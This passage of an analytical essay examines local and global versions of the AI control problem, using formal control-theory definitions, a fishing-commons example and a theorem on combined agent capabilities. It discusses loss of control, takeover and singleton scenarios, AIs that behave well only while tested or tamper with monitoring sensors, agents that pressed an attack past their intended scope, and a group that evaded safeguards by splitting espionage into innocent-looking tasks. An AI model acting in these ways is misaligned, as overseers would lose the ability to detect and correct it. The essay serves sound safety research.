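# Local and global versions of the AI control problem, and whether the global version can be solved

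## What the control problem asks

The AI control problem is how to ensure that an artificial intelligence, or every artificial intelligence in a society, produces only outcomes that people accept. Simple programs are easy to control. An engineer can read the code of a program that plays noughts and crosses and confirm that it will never do anything else. The problem gets harder as machines become more capable, and most writing on it concerns superintelligence, an artificial mind that greatly outperforms the best human minds across many general kinds of thinking.

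The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the problem its best-known form in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). The central question, as quoted in Rudnick's *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem* (2019), is how the sponsor of a project to build a superintelligence can make sure that the result would realise the sponsor's goals. Half of this is what economists have long studied as the principal-agent problem, in which the people a sponsor hires have interests of their own and may not do what the sponsor wants. *Superintelligence 13*, a reading guide to Bostrom's chapter, describes a second problem of this type, between the developer and the AI. A good record is much weaker evidence of trustworthiness in an AI than in an employee, because a capable AI with aims of its own could behave well for as long as people were testing it. Bostrom instead considers two families of method.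 Capability control restricts what the system can do, for instance by sealing it off from the outside world or fitting tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes what the system wants.

Bostrom's question is about control by a sponsor, whose goals may be good or bad. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replaces the sponsor with humanity as a whole. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) states the problem as how humanity can stay safely in control while benefiting from an intelligence superior to its own, and the journal version, *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), keeps that wording. Control by a sponsor and control by humanity raise different questions. The local version of the control problem is whether an operator can keep one identified system within acceptable outcomes. The global version is whether the joint behaviour of many systems, or the civilisation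 they belong to, can be kept within acceptable outcomes.

### Control as a feedback loop

The abstract of the *Bode Lecture 2016* (2016), a talk on the state of control engineering, describes the field's work as maintaining desirable performance by sensing changes in the environment and adapting to them. A household thermostat is a simple example. When set to 20 degrees, it subtracts its temperature reading from 20 and switches the heater on if the room is more than half a degree too cold. It switches the heater off when the room is half a degree too warm. If someone opens a window and the room cools, the thermostat needs no information about the window to turn the heater back on, because it measures the drop in temperature.

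Every controller in the later arguments, whether a person, a program or a government agency, runs some form of a loop in which it observes, compares what it observes with a target, acts, and observes again. The safe set is the collection of states that count as acceptable, which here are the temperatures the household will put up with, say 18 to 22 degrees. *Fundamental Controllability Limits*, a page by Ellen on the theoretical limits of controlling advanced AI, defines control similarly. System A controls system B if A can influence B so that B ends up in the states A desires. In practice, Ellen adds, this means detecting and modelling a system's effects, comparing them with some reference, and correcting them.

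The loop can fail at any step. A thermometer in the hall gives no information about a freezing bedroom, so control theorists would call the bedroom's temperature unobservable from that sensor. On a very cold night, a small heater may run constantly and still not reach 20 degrees, which means the target is outside the states the controller can bring about. The target itself may also be wrong. If a child has turned the dial to 35, the room will be unbearably hot even though the sensor, the comparison and the heater all work perfectly.

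A room is easier to control than an AI agent in one respect, because it has no goal of its own. An agent takes in information, compares the state of the world with its goal, and acts to close the gap. Edwin Chong, an engineer whom Yampolskiy quotes, concluded in 2017 that the AI control problem is one of "controlling controllers", and thought it not so different in principle from the problems in control textbooks. But the agent's goal makes the problem harder, because the agent can counteract a human correction just as a thermostat counteracts heat loss through an open window. Unlike a room, it might also tamper with the sensors used to monitor it.

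### Control and alignment

Alignment is a matter of what a system wants, and control of whether anyone can keep it within bounds. Gordon Worley's formal definition, which Yampolskiy reproduces, brings out the difference. Let H be a human and A an AI, and let U_H and U_A be the scores that each gives to the possible choices. Then A is aligned with H over a set of choices X if, for every x and y in X,

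U_H(x) ≤ U_H(y) implies U_A(x) ≤ U_A(y).

In words, whenever the human ranks y at least as high as x, so does the AI. An AI that was indifferent between all choices would satisfy this formula, which suggests that it is too weak. The formula includes no sensor, correction or off switch. Worley's fuller statement adds that H must know enough about A to believe that A shares H's values, which restores the observing half of the feedback loop.

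An AI can be controlled without being aligned, or aligned without being controlled. A hostile model inside a sealed computer is under control for as long as the seal holds, but it is not aligned. A benevolent superintelligence that no one could switch off would be aligned but not under control. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith focuses on avoiding an outcome he calls "loss of control," in which AIs seek power in ways that neither their users nor their designers intended, people fail to correct them, and the AIs end up as the dominant actors on the planet. His account leaves the AIs' motives open, because good motives, tight restrictions or some mixture of the two might prevent this outcome.

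Researchers use the term "AI control" loosely, and its meaning has shifted. In 2016 the researcher Paul Christiano used it for the task of getting AI systems to try to do the right thing, and counted value alignment as one aspect of that task. Today it also refers to a separate and narrower research programme, associated with the group Redwood Research, on using untrusted models without giving them the option of causing a catastrophe.

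### Four kinds of control

Yampolskiy uses one example to distinguish four answers to the question of how much a system must obey to count as controlled. In it, a passenger in a self-driving car says, "Please stop the car!"

Under explicit control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of a motorway. Under implicit control, it stops at the first safe opportunity, perhaps on the hard shoulder. Under aligned control, the system infers that the passenger probably wants a toilet and drives on to the next rest stop. Under delegated control, the car pulls up at a gym without being asked, because the system has worked out that some exercise would do the passenger good. Moving from explicit to delegated control shifts the choice of goal from the passenger to the system.

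Yampolskiy argues that none of the four can provide both safety and control with complete certainty, but he gives different reasons for each, and some are better than others. Against explicit control he offers a paradox. If an AI is ordered to "Disobey!", it disobeys by obeying and does as it was told by disobeying, so it fails to follow the order either way. The logic holds but proves little, because no agent can obey every possible order, and a human taxi driver would fail the same test. The passenger needs the car to stop on request, and the paradox doesn't show that it would fail to. The practical problems with explicit control are that the car may stop in fast traffic, as in the example, and that the person giving orders may mean harm.

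Yampolskiy's argument against delegated control responds to a proposal by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first AI safety researchers, that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. Yampolskiy objects that such an AI would serve an imagined, improved humanity, and that the people alive now would have no say. If control means having the last word, giving that up ends control by definition. The further claim that the result would be unsafe needs a separate argument, because it depends on how far the improved values would clash with present ones. Carlsmith accepts that voluntarily transferring power to AI systems could turn out badly, but he does not count it as a loss of control, so he and Yampolskiy could disagree about whether the same future is a failure of control.

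Yampolskiy has no separate proof for implicit and aligned control. He treats them as compromises between the two extremes, each giving up some safety for some control or the reverse, and he expects control to shrink as capability and autonomy grow. He allows for a balance point at which a system with reduced capability is very beneficial and carries only limited risk. Despite this large concession, he calls the problem unsolvable because he holds that partial safety does not count as safety when human extinction is possible. A reader who would accept a small, known risk can agree with much of his reasoning and still think implicit and aligned control are achievable. Any claim that control is impossible has to specify which kind it rules out, and with what degree of certainty.

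### Two senses of "impossible"

Yudkowsky (2008), in *On Doing the Impossible*, distinguished two uses of the word "impossible." It can refer to a mathematical proof that something cannot exist given stated axioms, or it can mean "I can't see any way to do that." He admitted that he had always used it in the second sense. He at first ignored the problem of building a friendly AI because it seemed obviously impossible, and later came to regard it as extremely difficult, which meant that he had to start working on it.

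Perpetual motion is his example of the first sense. People understand gears and the physics that governs them well enough to prove that no arrangement of gears, including those nobody has yet drawn, will run forever unaided. In the second sense, "impossible" describes the speaker's knowledge. Someone new to a field looks for a way to solve a problem, finds none, and calls it impossible, when a couple of years of study might have turned up several.

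A proof of the first type is only as strong as its axioms, as Rudnick's own argument illustrates. Rudnick claims that controlling a superintelligence is logically impossible, meaning that it happens in no possible world, not just that people in this one can't do it. The argument has three premises. A superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than every human, solving the control problem means limiting what it can do in some way, and whoever limits a superintelligence must be at least as intelligent as it is. A human who solved the problem would therefore be at least as intelligent as something more intelligent than all humans, which is a contradiction.

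The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on the premise about who can limit whom. Rudnick raises a possible counterexample, the *Ophiocordyceps* fungus, which infects an ant and works on its muscles until the ant climbs a plant, bites down on a leaf and dies. The fungus is less intelligent than the ant but still limits it. Rudnick answers that the premise covers only superintelligences, so an ant cannot refute it. That is correct, but the premise then needs some special reason why superintelligence should be an exception to a pattern that holds elsewhere in nature. Even a locked door, which has no intelligence, limits a clever prisoner. If "limit in some way" includes limits as crude as a missing network cable, the premise looks false, and if it means complete and lasting command, the argument doesn't rule out weaker forms of control.

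Yudkowsky and Yampolskiy also disagree about who has to prove what. In an essay that Yampolskiy quotes at length, Yudkowsky points out that calling friendly AI theoretically impossible is a claim about every possible design for a mind, so one working counterexample would disprove it. Yampolskiy replies that nobody has shown the problem to be solvable even in principle, and that computer scientists normally check whether a problem belongs to a known unsolvable class before spending money on it. Both points are fair, and they leave the question open. A solution may exist even though nobody has found one, but the lack of an impossibility proof doesn't guarantee that somebody will find one in time.

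### What is at stake

Turchin, Denkenberger and Green (2019) observe in *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* that most proposals explain how to align or box a particular AI, but not how to prevent the creation of dangerous ones. A laboratory with a flawless method would make only its own model safe. Carlsmith, who sets out to solve the problem for superintelligent systems, concedes that one actor's success would be "very much not enough", because a rogue AI might already be loose, the careful actor might hold too little of the world's power, or its method might be too slow to keep up in a race. People could also use an AI they control to do harm. If a doomsday cult builds an AI to destroy the world and the AI sets about doing so, it has not gone rogue in Carlsmith's sense, because it is doing what the cult intended.

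If nobody can control even one superintelligence, the case for not building any becomes much stronger. Yampolskiy wants limited moratoriums and partial bans to be considered, alongside more safety research, which he thinks can reduce the danger without removing it. Christiano has suggested that a proof of impossibility would be useful, since no one wants to build an unaligned AI and the proof would make it easier to agree not to. Yampolskiy also reasons that many AIs are harder to make safe than one, so a proof that one can't be controlled would make it unnecessary to analyze many. This holds only in a world that builds them. A society that builds no superintelligent agents has avoided the local problem without solving it, and Carlsmith counts avoidance among the ways not to fail, even if it means giving up the benefits.

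But a lasting ban needs a feedback loop too. Somebody has to find out who is building what, compare it with what the agreement allows, and step in when there is a violation. A proof that one machine is uncontrollable would support such a ban, but a proof broad enough to cover every attempt to steer a civilisation would also count against the ban, since the ban is itself such an attempt.

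## Where the line between local and global falls

Writers on AI safety have separated the local problem from the global one in at least four ways. Some go by the number of machines, some by whose wishes matter, some by what happens when machines interact, and some mainly by how much say people have left.

### Four ways to draw it

Turchin and colleagues distinguish local from global solutions by how many AIs they cover. A local solution affects only one AI, while a global solution ensures that no AI on Earth is dangerous, including any not yet built. They sort global solutions into four classes, mainly by how many AIs end up existing. In their account, a local method can become global if something spreads it everywhere, such as an international agreement that requires every laboratory to use it.

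Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, draw the line by whose goals count. An AI has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It has social alignment if its goals fit those of society, taking into account everyone it affects. The gap between the two consists of what economists call externalities, which are uncompensated effects on people who did not agree to them. In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation model to keep people on a social network for as long as possible, and political polarisation rises. This is a failure of direct alignment if Mark never wanted it and is dismayed. If he finds out and carries on, the same model, causing the same harm, is doing what its operator wants, so the failure is social.

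Korinek and Balwit also allow for levels between the operator and humanity. A company's AI can serve its workers, shareholders and suppliers while taking customers from a rival. A country whose laws permit competition would not call the AI misaligned for harming the rival in this way.

Researchers who work on multi-agent systems study how AIs interact when several of them share a task or a market. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, distinguishes intra-agent alignment, which concerns one agent, from collective alignment, which is whether agents remain aligned as a group. He credits the distinction to Hung and colleagues (2026), whose simulated team of medical agents drifted away from the ethical positions its members started with. Carichon, Khandelwal and colleagues (2025), in *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment*, illustrate the problem with an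 earthquake. Four AI agents, acting for a charity, two national governments and a logistics company, have to get medical aid to the victims. All four want the aid to arrive, but the charity wants it to go where the need is greatest, each government wants its own citizens to come first, and the company wants to keep costs down. Even if every agent serves its client faithfully, the aid might go to the wrong people.

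Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well at present partly because they can't run without them. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers to recruit, and a firm needs staff. If AI takes over this work, institutions will be under less pressure to serve people, who could permanently lose their influence over all three without any machine rebelling. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, describes the same worry as the second of two phases. A world that gets through the first phase must still find a stable arrangement in which people keep effective control even though AI outclasses them in essentially every domain, by a growing margin. The alternative he mentions is to plan for losing control and try to make the result good anyway, which he thinks would be very hard.

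The same world can pass one of these tests and fail another, as four imagined worlds illustrate.

| Imagined world | Is every AI on Earth safe? | Does each AI serve society's goals? | Do AIs stay aligned in groups? | Do people keep their influence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone obeys a ban on AI | Yes | No AIs exist | No AIs exist | Yes |
| One kind superintelligence governs and nobody can overrule it | Yes | Yes | Only one AI exists | No |
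| Existing AIs all behave well, but anyone could build a dangerous one | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, so far |
| Shops' pricing agents learn to overcharge customers together | Yes, if only catastrophes count as dangerous | No | No | Yes |

A proof about one column may therefore not settle the others. Proving that people can't keep their influence over a superintelligence does not prove that the superintelligence will harm them, because the second world remains possible.

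### One definition for both versions

Control theory offers a common form for all four questions. Take a bank that lets an AI agent trade shares on its behalf. Let x_i(t) be the state of this agent, system i, at time t, including the orders it has placed. Its safe set S_i might be every state in which it has broken no law and lost less than a million pounds. C_i is the collection of controllers that the bank may use, such as a program that blocks large orders or a supervisor with an off switch. D_i is the collection of disturbances that the controller must cope with, from a sudden fall in prices to a hacker's forged instructions. T is how long the control has to last, and p is the highest chance of failure that the bank will accept. The local version has a solution if

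there is a controller c in C_i such that, for every disturbance d in D_i,
Pr[x_i(t) is in S_i at every time t from 0 to T] ≥ 1 − p.

In words, the bank can pick one permitted controller that keeps the agent within acceptable states for the whole period, with a chance of failure no greater than p, whichever of the listed disturbances occurs.

The global version has the same form and a much larger state. Let there be n systems, and let e(t) be the state of their surroundings, which include people, laws, markets and the natural world. The joint state is z(t) = (x_1(t), …, x_n(t), e(t)), and n can grow as people build more systems. G is the safe set for the whole. C now contains sets of controllers that may operate side by side, such as company filters, government inspections and treaties, and D contains the disturbances to the whole. The global version has a solution if

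there is a set of controllers c in C such that, for every disturbance d in D,
Pr[z(t) is in G at every time t from 0 to T] ≥ 1 − p.

The order of the phrases matters because the bank must choose its controller before it knows what disturbance will come. Its task would be far easier if it could see the disturbance first, just as a family could heat its home more cheaply if it knew the whole winter's weather in October. The controller can still react to events, but the bank must set the rule for how it reacts beforehand.

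The local and global versions also differ in what counts as a disturbance. For a single bank, the trading agents of every other bank belong to D_i. The bank can't alter them and only has to withstand them. In the global version, those agents are part of z, and somebody has to keep their joint behaviour within bounds. A local guarantee holds only while the rest of the world stays within the disturbances the operator planned for.

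All four distinctions fit this form. Turchin and colleagues choose a G that excludes AI catastrophes and let n include machines that do not exist yet. Korinek and Balwit distinguish a safe set drawn by the operator alone from one drawn by everyone affected. Researchers on collective alignment put a group of agents into z and usually leave out most of the world. Kulveit and colleagues add to G the condition that people still have influence.

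### How the answer changes

A larger C or G can only make a solution easier to find, while more disturbances, a longer T or a smaller p can only make it harder. So two people who agree on all the facts can still disagree about whether control is possible, because they have specified these terms differently.

The difficulty of control depends most obviously on which controllers are available. A bank that may switch its agent off at any moment can control it more easily than a bank whose contracts oblige it to trade around the clock. In the global version, the difficulty depends largely on whether C includes measures that many people would reject, such as the surveillance of every large computer.

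Großmann argues that alignment is not solvable, but he accepts that narrow, well-specified objectives are achievable under restricted conditions. He denies that success can be guaranteed across open-ended deployment, where a system may meet almost anything. His position therefore allows solutions when the set of disturbances D_i is small, as it might be for a warehouse robot, but not when D_i covers whatever an open world might produce.

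T and p have to be set together, because a small yearly risk builds up. With an independent 1 per cent chance of failure each year, the chance of a century without failure is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. To hold the risk for the whole century to 1 per cent, the yearly risk has to be about one in 10,000. Over an unlimited T, any constant yearly risk above zero makes failure certain in the end, but if the risk is 1 per cent in the first year and halves every year after that, the total always stays below 2 per cent. Anyone arguing that control must eventually fail therefore has to explain why the risk would not fall fast enough. Yampolskiy's demand for complete certainty amounts to setting p at zero, which even a falling risk can't satisfy.

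For G, Turchin and colleagues list five levels of safety. At the lowest, at least one human survives, possibly in a zoo. At the second, a group of survivors may be able to rebuild civilisation to some extent. The third is a world with no advanced AI, the fourth is today's civilisation with better medicine, less crime and more goods, and the fifth is a superintelligence that does people as much good as possible. They accept only the top three. If G meant only "not extinct", a scheme that reliably led to the human zoo would solve the control problem, though almost nobody would want it.

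People have to define the safe set before they know the outcome. Großmann imagines an AI that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2000. It might have counted as aligned by what people knew and wanted then. If Transformers later severely harmed society, a critic who judged only by consequences could then call the original system misaligned. If S_i and T were fixed in advance, the critic would have to say which condition the system broke, and by when.

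### The trivial solution

Turchin and colleagues' third level is a problem for the claim that the global version can't be solved. If G is every world free of AI catastrophe, and C includes a ban on AI that everyone obeys, then the ban is a solution, because no AI exists to push the world out of G, however long T is and whatever else happens. The ban achieves less if G also excludes pandemics and nuclear war, which a world without AI could still suffer. The local version has an equally trivial solution, since an operator can keep an agent harmless by never switching it on.

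The objection that no ban is perfectly obeyed concerns which controllers people actually have, and so what belongs in C. Turchin and colleagues, for example, think that only a powerful world government could make a ban work. If C contains only bans that human inspectors must enforce, success depends on things like hidden laboratories and smuggled chips, and a theorem about how machines behave would not settle whether such a ban succeeds.

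"No solution" therefore has to mean that no allowed set of controllers can keep z in both G and B, where B is the set of worlds that preserve some stated benefit or freedom. B might require that AI keeps producing new medicines, or that companies stay free to train whatever models they like.

The choice of B alone can determine whether control is possible. If B includes everybody's freedom to build any AI, a doomsday cult has that freedom too, and nobody could stop the cult without leaving B, so control is impossible by definition. If B requires only that people can still play chess against a computer, they can ban anything more capable without losing anything B protects. The cases worth arguing about lie between these two, such as a world in which AI does most scientific research. A government told that control is impossible needs to know which benefits it would have to give up to make control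 possible.

### Hard cases

Suppose a company runs a million copies of one model, and each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of serious failure in a given year. By the local definition, every copy is equally well controlled. If the copies fail independently, there is one failure a year on average, and the chance of at least one in a given year is about 63 per cent. Suppose instead that the copies share a flaw, so that a single event makes all of them fail. Each year there is then a one-in-a-million chance that all million fail together, and otherwise none fail. In both cases, the average is one failure a year and p is the same for every copy.

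Which of these is worse depends on G. A society that could not survive even one failure should prefer the shared flaw, because it makes a year with any failure very unlikely. Independent copies are better for a society that can absorb single failures but not a million at once. Copies can also influence one another. De Marzo and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, found that conformity could push a population of agents, all running one model, away from the opinion it would otherwise settle on. A million copies are therefore a global case, even though one company trained them and could perhaps correct them all with a single update.

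Controlling a team of agents inside one firm could be a local or a global problem. If the firm can watch every agent and stop any of them, its manager can treat the team as one system, and controlling it is a local problem. For an engineer responsible for just one agent, the other agents are disturbances, and the team's behaviour is a global problem on a small scale. The local version needs a boundary and an operator with authority over everything inside it, and the boundary can enclose an agent, a team or a firm.

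Sometimes there is no such operator. Turchin and colleagues list the possibility of a self-improving organisation that is superintelligent as a whole, including its employees, owners and computers. The people who would normally give the orders are then part of the system, so any outside operator would have to be something like a court or a regulator.

A single AI powerful enough to affect everything is one system with one operator, but whether controlling it is a local problem depends on S_i. If S_i requires only that the AI obeys, the AI can remain in S_i while its operator uses it to ruin everyone else. If S_i requires that the whole world stays in G, the operator has taken on the global problem.

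The same difficulty arises with a singleton, Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the highest level, such as a world government or an AI, that can prevent any challenge to its rule. A singleton seems to turn the global version into a local one, because whoever controls it controls everything that matters. Turchin and colleagues name this as a way for a local solution to become global, with the first AI built on that solution becoming the only world power. Similarly, Korinek and Balwit say the social problem would reduce to the direct one if society had complete and well-defined preferences, and itself created, operated and fully controlled the AI.

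This reduction requires three things besides a lack of rivals. The singleton's power must extend to everything that could push the world out of G, including accidents. Its own safe set must guarantee G, which obedience alone does not do. Its operator must also want what society wants. Korinek and Balwit observe that a perfect altruist who runs an AI on everyone's behalf becomes a dictator as soon as society's real preferences change or turn out to differ from what the altruist believed.

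The path to a singleton also counts, because the definition requires the world to be in G at every moment from 0 to T, including while one AI gains power over all the others. If G excludes wars fought to establish a safe world order, such a war would already be a failure. Turchin and colleagues warn that the idea of using the first AI to take over the world gives people a motive to militarise AI.

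A singleton also does not have to be one machine. Turchin and colleagues suggest that a network of AIs able to reach unanimous decisions on important topics would effectively be a singleton. The global problem would then remain within the singleton, because people would have to make sure that its members keep agreeing and that what they agree on is acceptable.

### Whether anyone has ever controlled a civilisation

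All of this assumes that keeping a civilisation within bounds is a reasonable thing to want. In *A thought on how we describe existential risks from misaligned AI*, Ben Garfinkel questions the now-common phrase "humanity losing control of its future". He argues that, in a fairly strong sense, humanity has never had such control. Over the past ten thousand years, farming displaced hunting and gathering, states grew more complex, slavery became common and disease increased sharply, and no one decided that any of this should happen. No one seems to have meaningfully chosen the modern world either, or even to have understood its arrival. If he is right, the global version requires more control than people have ever had, and a proof that nobody can control a civilisation full of AI might describe a situation humanity has always been in.

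One reply is that keeping the world out of a few particular states is a weaker demand than steering it to a chosen one, because G then contains nearly all states rather than very few. A person on a raft in a strong current may be unable to choose a landing place but still able to push off from the rocks. Such a G is also easier to agree on. Korinek and Balwit point out that people who can't agree on a ranking of every choice will still agree about many of the most important ones, such as the value of saving lives.

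I find no reason to think that the reply disposes of the objection entirely.

Prehistoric people avoided extinction too, but largely because nobody had the means to cause it, so their survival is poor evidence that anyone was in control. A weak demand over a very long T can also be harder to meet than a strong one over a short T. A G wide enough to be achievable may include a great deal of misery, since humanity survived everything on Garfinkel's list. Anyone who counts the spread of slavery as a failure wants a smaller G, and by that standard civilisations left the safe set long ago.

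Garfinkel's objection applies most strongly to gradual disempowerment, because Kulveit and colleagues make human influence itself a condition of success. But their argument does not require that humanity ever chose its course. Although early farmers did not plan the states that formed around them, the rulers of those states depended on their harvests and labour. AI could end this kind of dependence, though it never guaranteed good treatment, since slave-owners depended on their slaves and treated them terribly.

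### Hanson's case that failures stay local

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that failures of control would often reach the whole world. In *An Outside View of AI Control* (2017), he imagines a future in which software does almost every job. He assumes that there has been no sudden intelligence explosion, that nobody has copied human brains into computers, and that the world is mostly at peace. He argues from the history of machines and organisations that most innovation arrives as many small contributions, so no single system gets far ahead of the rest. He also argues that most software does narrow tasks, where the main dangers are that it does them badly or that a hostile party seizes it.

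AI safety researchers worry about AI that pursues the wrong goal very effectively. This danger arises mainly in tasks of wide scope, such as investment, management, law and government. Even there, Hanson argues, the losses fall mainly on the people involved. Customers who let an AI choose their dates may have bad dates, and investors may lose their money in a firm that lets AI make its key decisions. Since the people who set up a system suffer when it fails, they have good reason to improve its controls. He expects future organisations to have waste and parasites, as present ones do, but he expects people to still get more of what they want than before.

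Hanson uses "local" to mean that the loss is limited, not that only one system is involved. In terms of the definition, he claims that z usually stays in G when x_i leaves S_i. His reason is that the people who set a system to work are the main ones to suffer when it goes wrong, but two cases weaken this assumption. Mark's recommendation model harms people who never use the social network, because they have to live with the polarised politics. Großmann recounts a hacking incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, which the evaluation group METR investigated in 2026. AI agents continued an attack on external infrastructure even though one of them had noted that it was outside the intended scope. Neither case amounts to a global catastrophe, so both are compatible with Hanson's conclusion.

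Hanson, too, concedes that people coordinate on ever larger scales, so "local" losses will grow. One of his examples, an AI that tells the police whom to jail, could already affect a whole country. He also concedes that wars and revolutions may come faster in a faster economy, and he has estimated that an AI economy might double every month. He put AI of this kind several centuries away, which now looks far too long. This matters more for his advice to save resources and work on the problem later than for his argument about where losses fall.

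Gradual disempowerment is a harder problem for Hanson's view, because it could happen in the peaceful world he describes, without an intelligence explosion. Hanson expects AIs to keep one another in check through law, property rights and similar institutions, and he hopes the same rules will protect people. Laws that stop AIs from stealing from each other, for example, may also stop them from stealing from people. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that institutions would keep protecting people once the institutions no longer depended on them. Whether losses stay local in Hanson's future depends largely on who is right about this.

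## Whether controlling every system controls the whole

Hanson expects people to improve the controls on systems that hurt them. Suppose they succeed completely, and every AI stays within the acceptable states that its operator has chosen. The world as a whole may still not stay within acceptable states, because what is true of each part is often not true of the parts together. For example, a lift may be able to carry any one of ten people but not all ten at once. Controlling every system can fail to control the whole because owners want different things, because rare failures become likely when there are enough systems, or because systems can do things together that none of them can do alone.

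### Ten obedient fishing AIs

Ten companies fish the same waters, which hold 1,000 tonnes of fish, and each company has an AI to run its boats. The stock grows by 20 per cent a year. Each company orders its AI to catch 30 tonnes a year by legal means, and every AI does exactly that. If F is the stock at the end of one year, the stock at the end of the next is

1.2 × F − 300.

The stock falls from 900 tonnes to 780, 636, 463, 256 and then 7 over the first six years. In year seven the boats catch all that is left, about 8 tonnes, which ends the fishery.

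If the safe set for the fishery is any stock above 500 tonnes, the world leaves it in year four. But every AI stays in its own safe set until year seven, so all ten companies could truthfully report six years of perfect control. The problem is the total catch, which nobody's orders mention. Six of these AIs could fish indefinitely, because they would take 180 tonnes a year from a stock that grows by 200. With seven, the stock would shrink by only 10 tonnes in the first year, but the shortfall would widen as the stock fell, and the fish would run out in year 17.

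Making the AIs more obedient can't help, since they already obey perfectly. It hardly helps if one company fishes less, either. If one of the ten cut its catch from 30 tonnes to 20, the stock would still run out in year seven, and if it stopped fishing, the other nine would exhaust the stock a year later. An AI with what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment might refuse its owner's order, but a single refusal would make the stock last only one year longer.

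Economists call this pattern the tragedy of the commons. Human crews have emptied fisheries without AI, though fishing communities have also often agreed on limits and kept to them. The collapse in the example happens because the orders never change. The example therefore shows that solving ten local problems can leave the global one unsolved, and that the companies also need an arrangement among themselves.

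### A million rare failures

Even when owners agree about everything, a failure somewhere can become likely if there are enough systems. If a million copies of one model each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of failing in a year, the chance that none fails is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37 per cent. In principle, better local control solves this problem. The chance that at least one system fails is never greater than the sum of the separate chances, whether or not the failures are independent, so a million systems that each have a one-in-100-million chance of failing have at most a 1 per cent chance of any failure. But it is hard to confirm that a system is this reliable. To be 95 per cent confident that a failure rate is below one in 100 million, a tester needs about 300 million trials without a failure. If the number of systems grows tenfold, the acceptable failure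 rate for each one falls to a tenth of what it was, and the tester needs ten times as many trials.

The sum also holds only if each figure is the chance of failure in the real world, with all the other systems running. A test of one system on its own may miss a failure that other systems set off. Großmann adds that an AI able to copy itself could spread one fault to many other systems. In the review *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Cooperative AI Foundation, August 2026), Anderson is more worried about shared surroundings. Many agents may work in the same code repository or read the same website, and if something there leads one of them to misbehave, the others may do so at the same moment. He recommends monitoring a group of agents with an AI from a different family of models, so that it is less likely to share their fault.

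Correlation between agents can do damage even when no agent breaks a rule. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes an experiment in which groups of nine agents had up to eight jobs to complete and did better when their requests were more evenly spread. Each agent saw a number, which was the same for all nine agents in some groups and different for each agent in others. Across all the groups, the two conditions used exactly the same set of prompts. With a model called Sol, groups completed 5.12 jobs on average when their members saw the same number and 7.25 when the numbers differed. The agents' individual choices were almost the same overall, with 160 of 216 requests going to one particular option in the first condition and 158 in the second. Testing the agents one at a time would therefore not have distinguished the two conditions.

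### Spera's theorem on combined capabilities

Two systems may be harmless separately and dangerous together because each has something the other lacks. In *Safety is Non-Compositional*, Spera (2026) turned this into a theorem about capabilities, meaning things a system can do, such as searching a database. Some capabilities become available only when a system has several others at once. The closure of a set of capabilities A, written cl(A), is A plus every capability a system can gain from it, directly or through several steps. A set is safe if its closure contains no forbidden capability.

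The proof is a counterexample with three capabilities. Spera uses abstract symbols, but a hospital makes a good illustration. Let u₁ be the ability to read patients' records, u₂ the ability to send messages outside the hospital, and f the ability to leak patients' records, which the hospital forbids. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together make f available. One agent has u₁ and another has u₂. Then

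cl({u₁}) = {u₁}
cl({u₂}) = {u₂}
cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each agent is safe because it cannot reach f alone, but the two together are unsafe. So the union of safe sets can be unsafe, as the theorem states.

The counterexample works only if some rule requires at least two capabilities together. If every rule had a single precondition, anything two agents could reach together would already be reachable by one of them alone. Spera therefore checked 900 records of AI agents at work, taken from two public benchmarks, and found joint preconditions in 42.6 per cent of them. That figure counts ordinary combinations, such as needing both a flight and a hotel before issuing an itinerary, so it doesn't measure how often agents could combine to do something forbidden.

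Spera grants that the mathematics is elementary and that the phenomenon is not new. Security researchers have studied for decades how an attacker can combine several harmless permissions into a harmful one. The paper is of interest because of its implications for AI developers, who often test components separately and then connect them. Anderson describes such a case, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A hacking group, GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's Claude models for espionage. The group had Claude split the campaign into tasks that looked innocent, then gave them to other Claude agents, which carried them out.

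The theorem covers only what agents can reach, not what they want. In the GTG-1002 case, the hackers supplied the goal. The two hospital agents might work side by side for years without leaking anything, just as most pairs of employees never commit the frauds they could commit together. The theorem also assumes that the agents pool everything they have, which isn't true if the hospital can keep them apart, as some safety designs try to do.

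Spera goes too far in also claiming that better design of the components cannot repair the failure. If the hospital refuses to let any agent send messages outside, then no combination of its agents can reach f, and an inspector can confirm this by checking each agent separately. But the hospital loses a useful capability, and it has to know which combination to worry about before it can write the rule. Spera's method for finding such combinations is to list every minimal unsafe set, meaning an unsafe set that becomes safe when any one capability is removed. A group of agents is unsafe exactly when its pooled capabilities include one of the sets on the list. Checking a group against the list is quick, but compiling the list can take a very long time, and a list compiled from incomplete rules will have gaps.

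### When local guarantees add up

Engineers have a method for proving that a whole system is safe from facts about its parts. In assume-guarantee reasoning, each part comes with a contract that has two halves, an assumption about the part's surroundings and a guarantee about its behaviour when the assumption holds. The simplest rule, which appears in *Abstraction and Learning for Infinite-State Compositional Verification* (2013), concerns two components, M₁ and M₂, and a safety property P:

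if M₁ satisfies P whenever its surroundings satisfy A,
and M₂ satisfies A,
then M₁ and M₂ together satisfy P.

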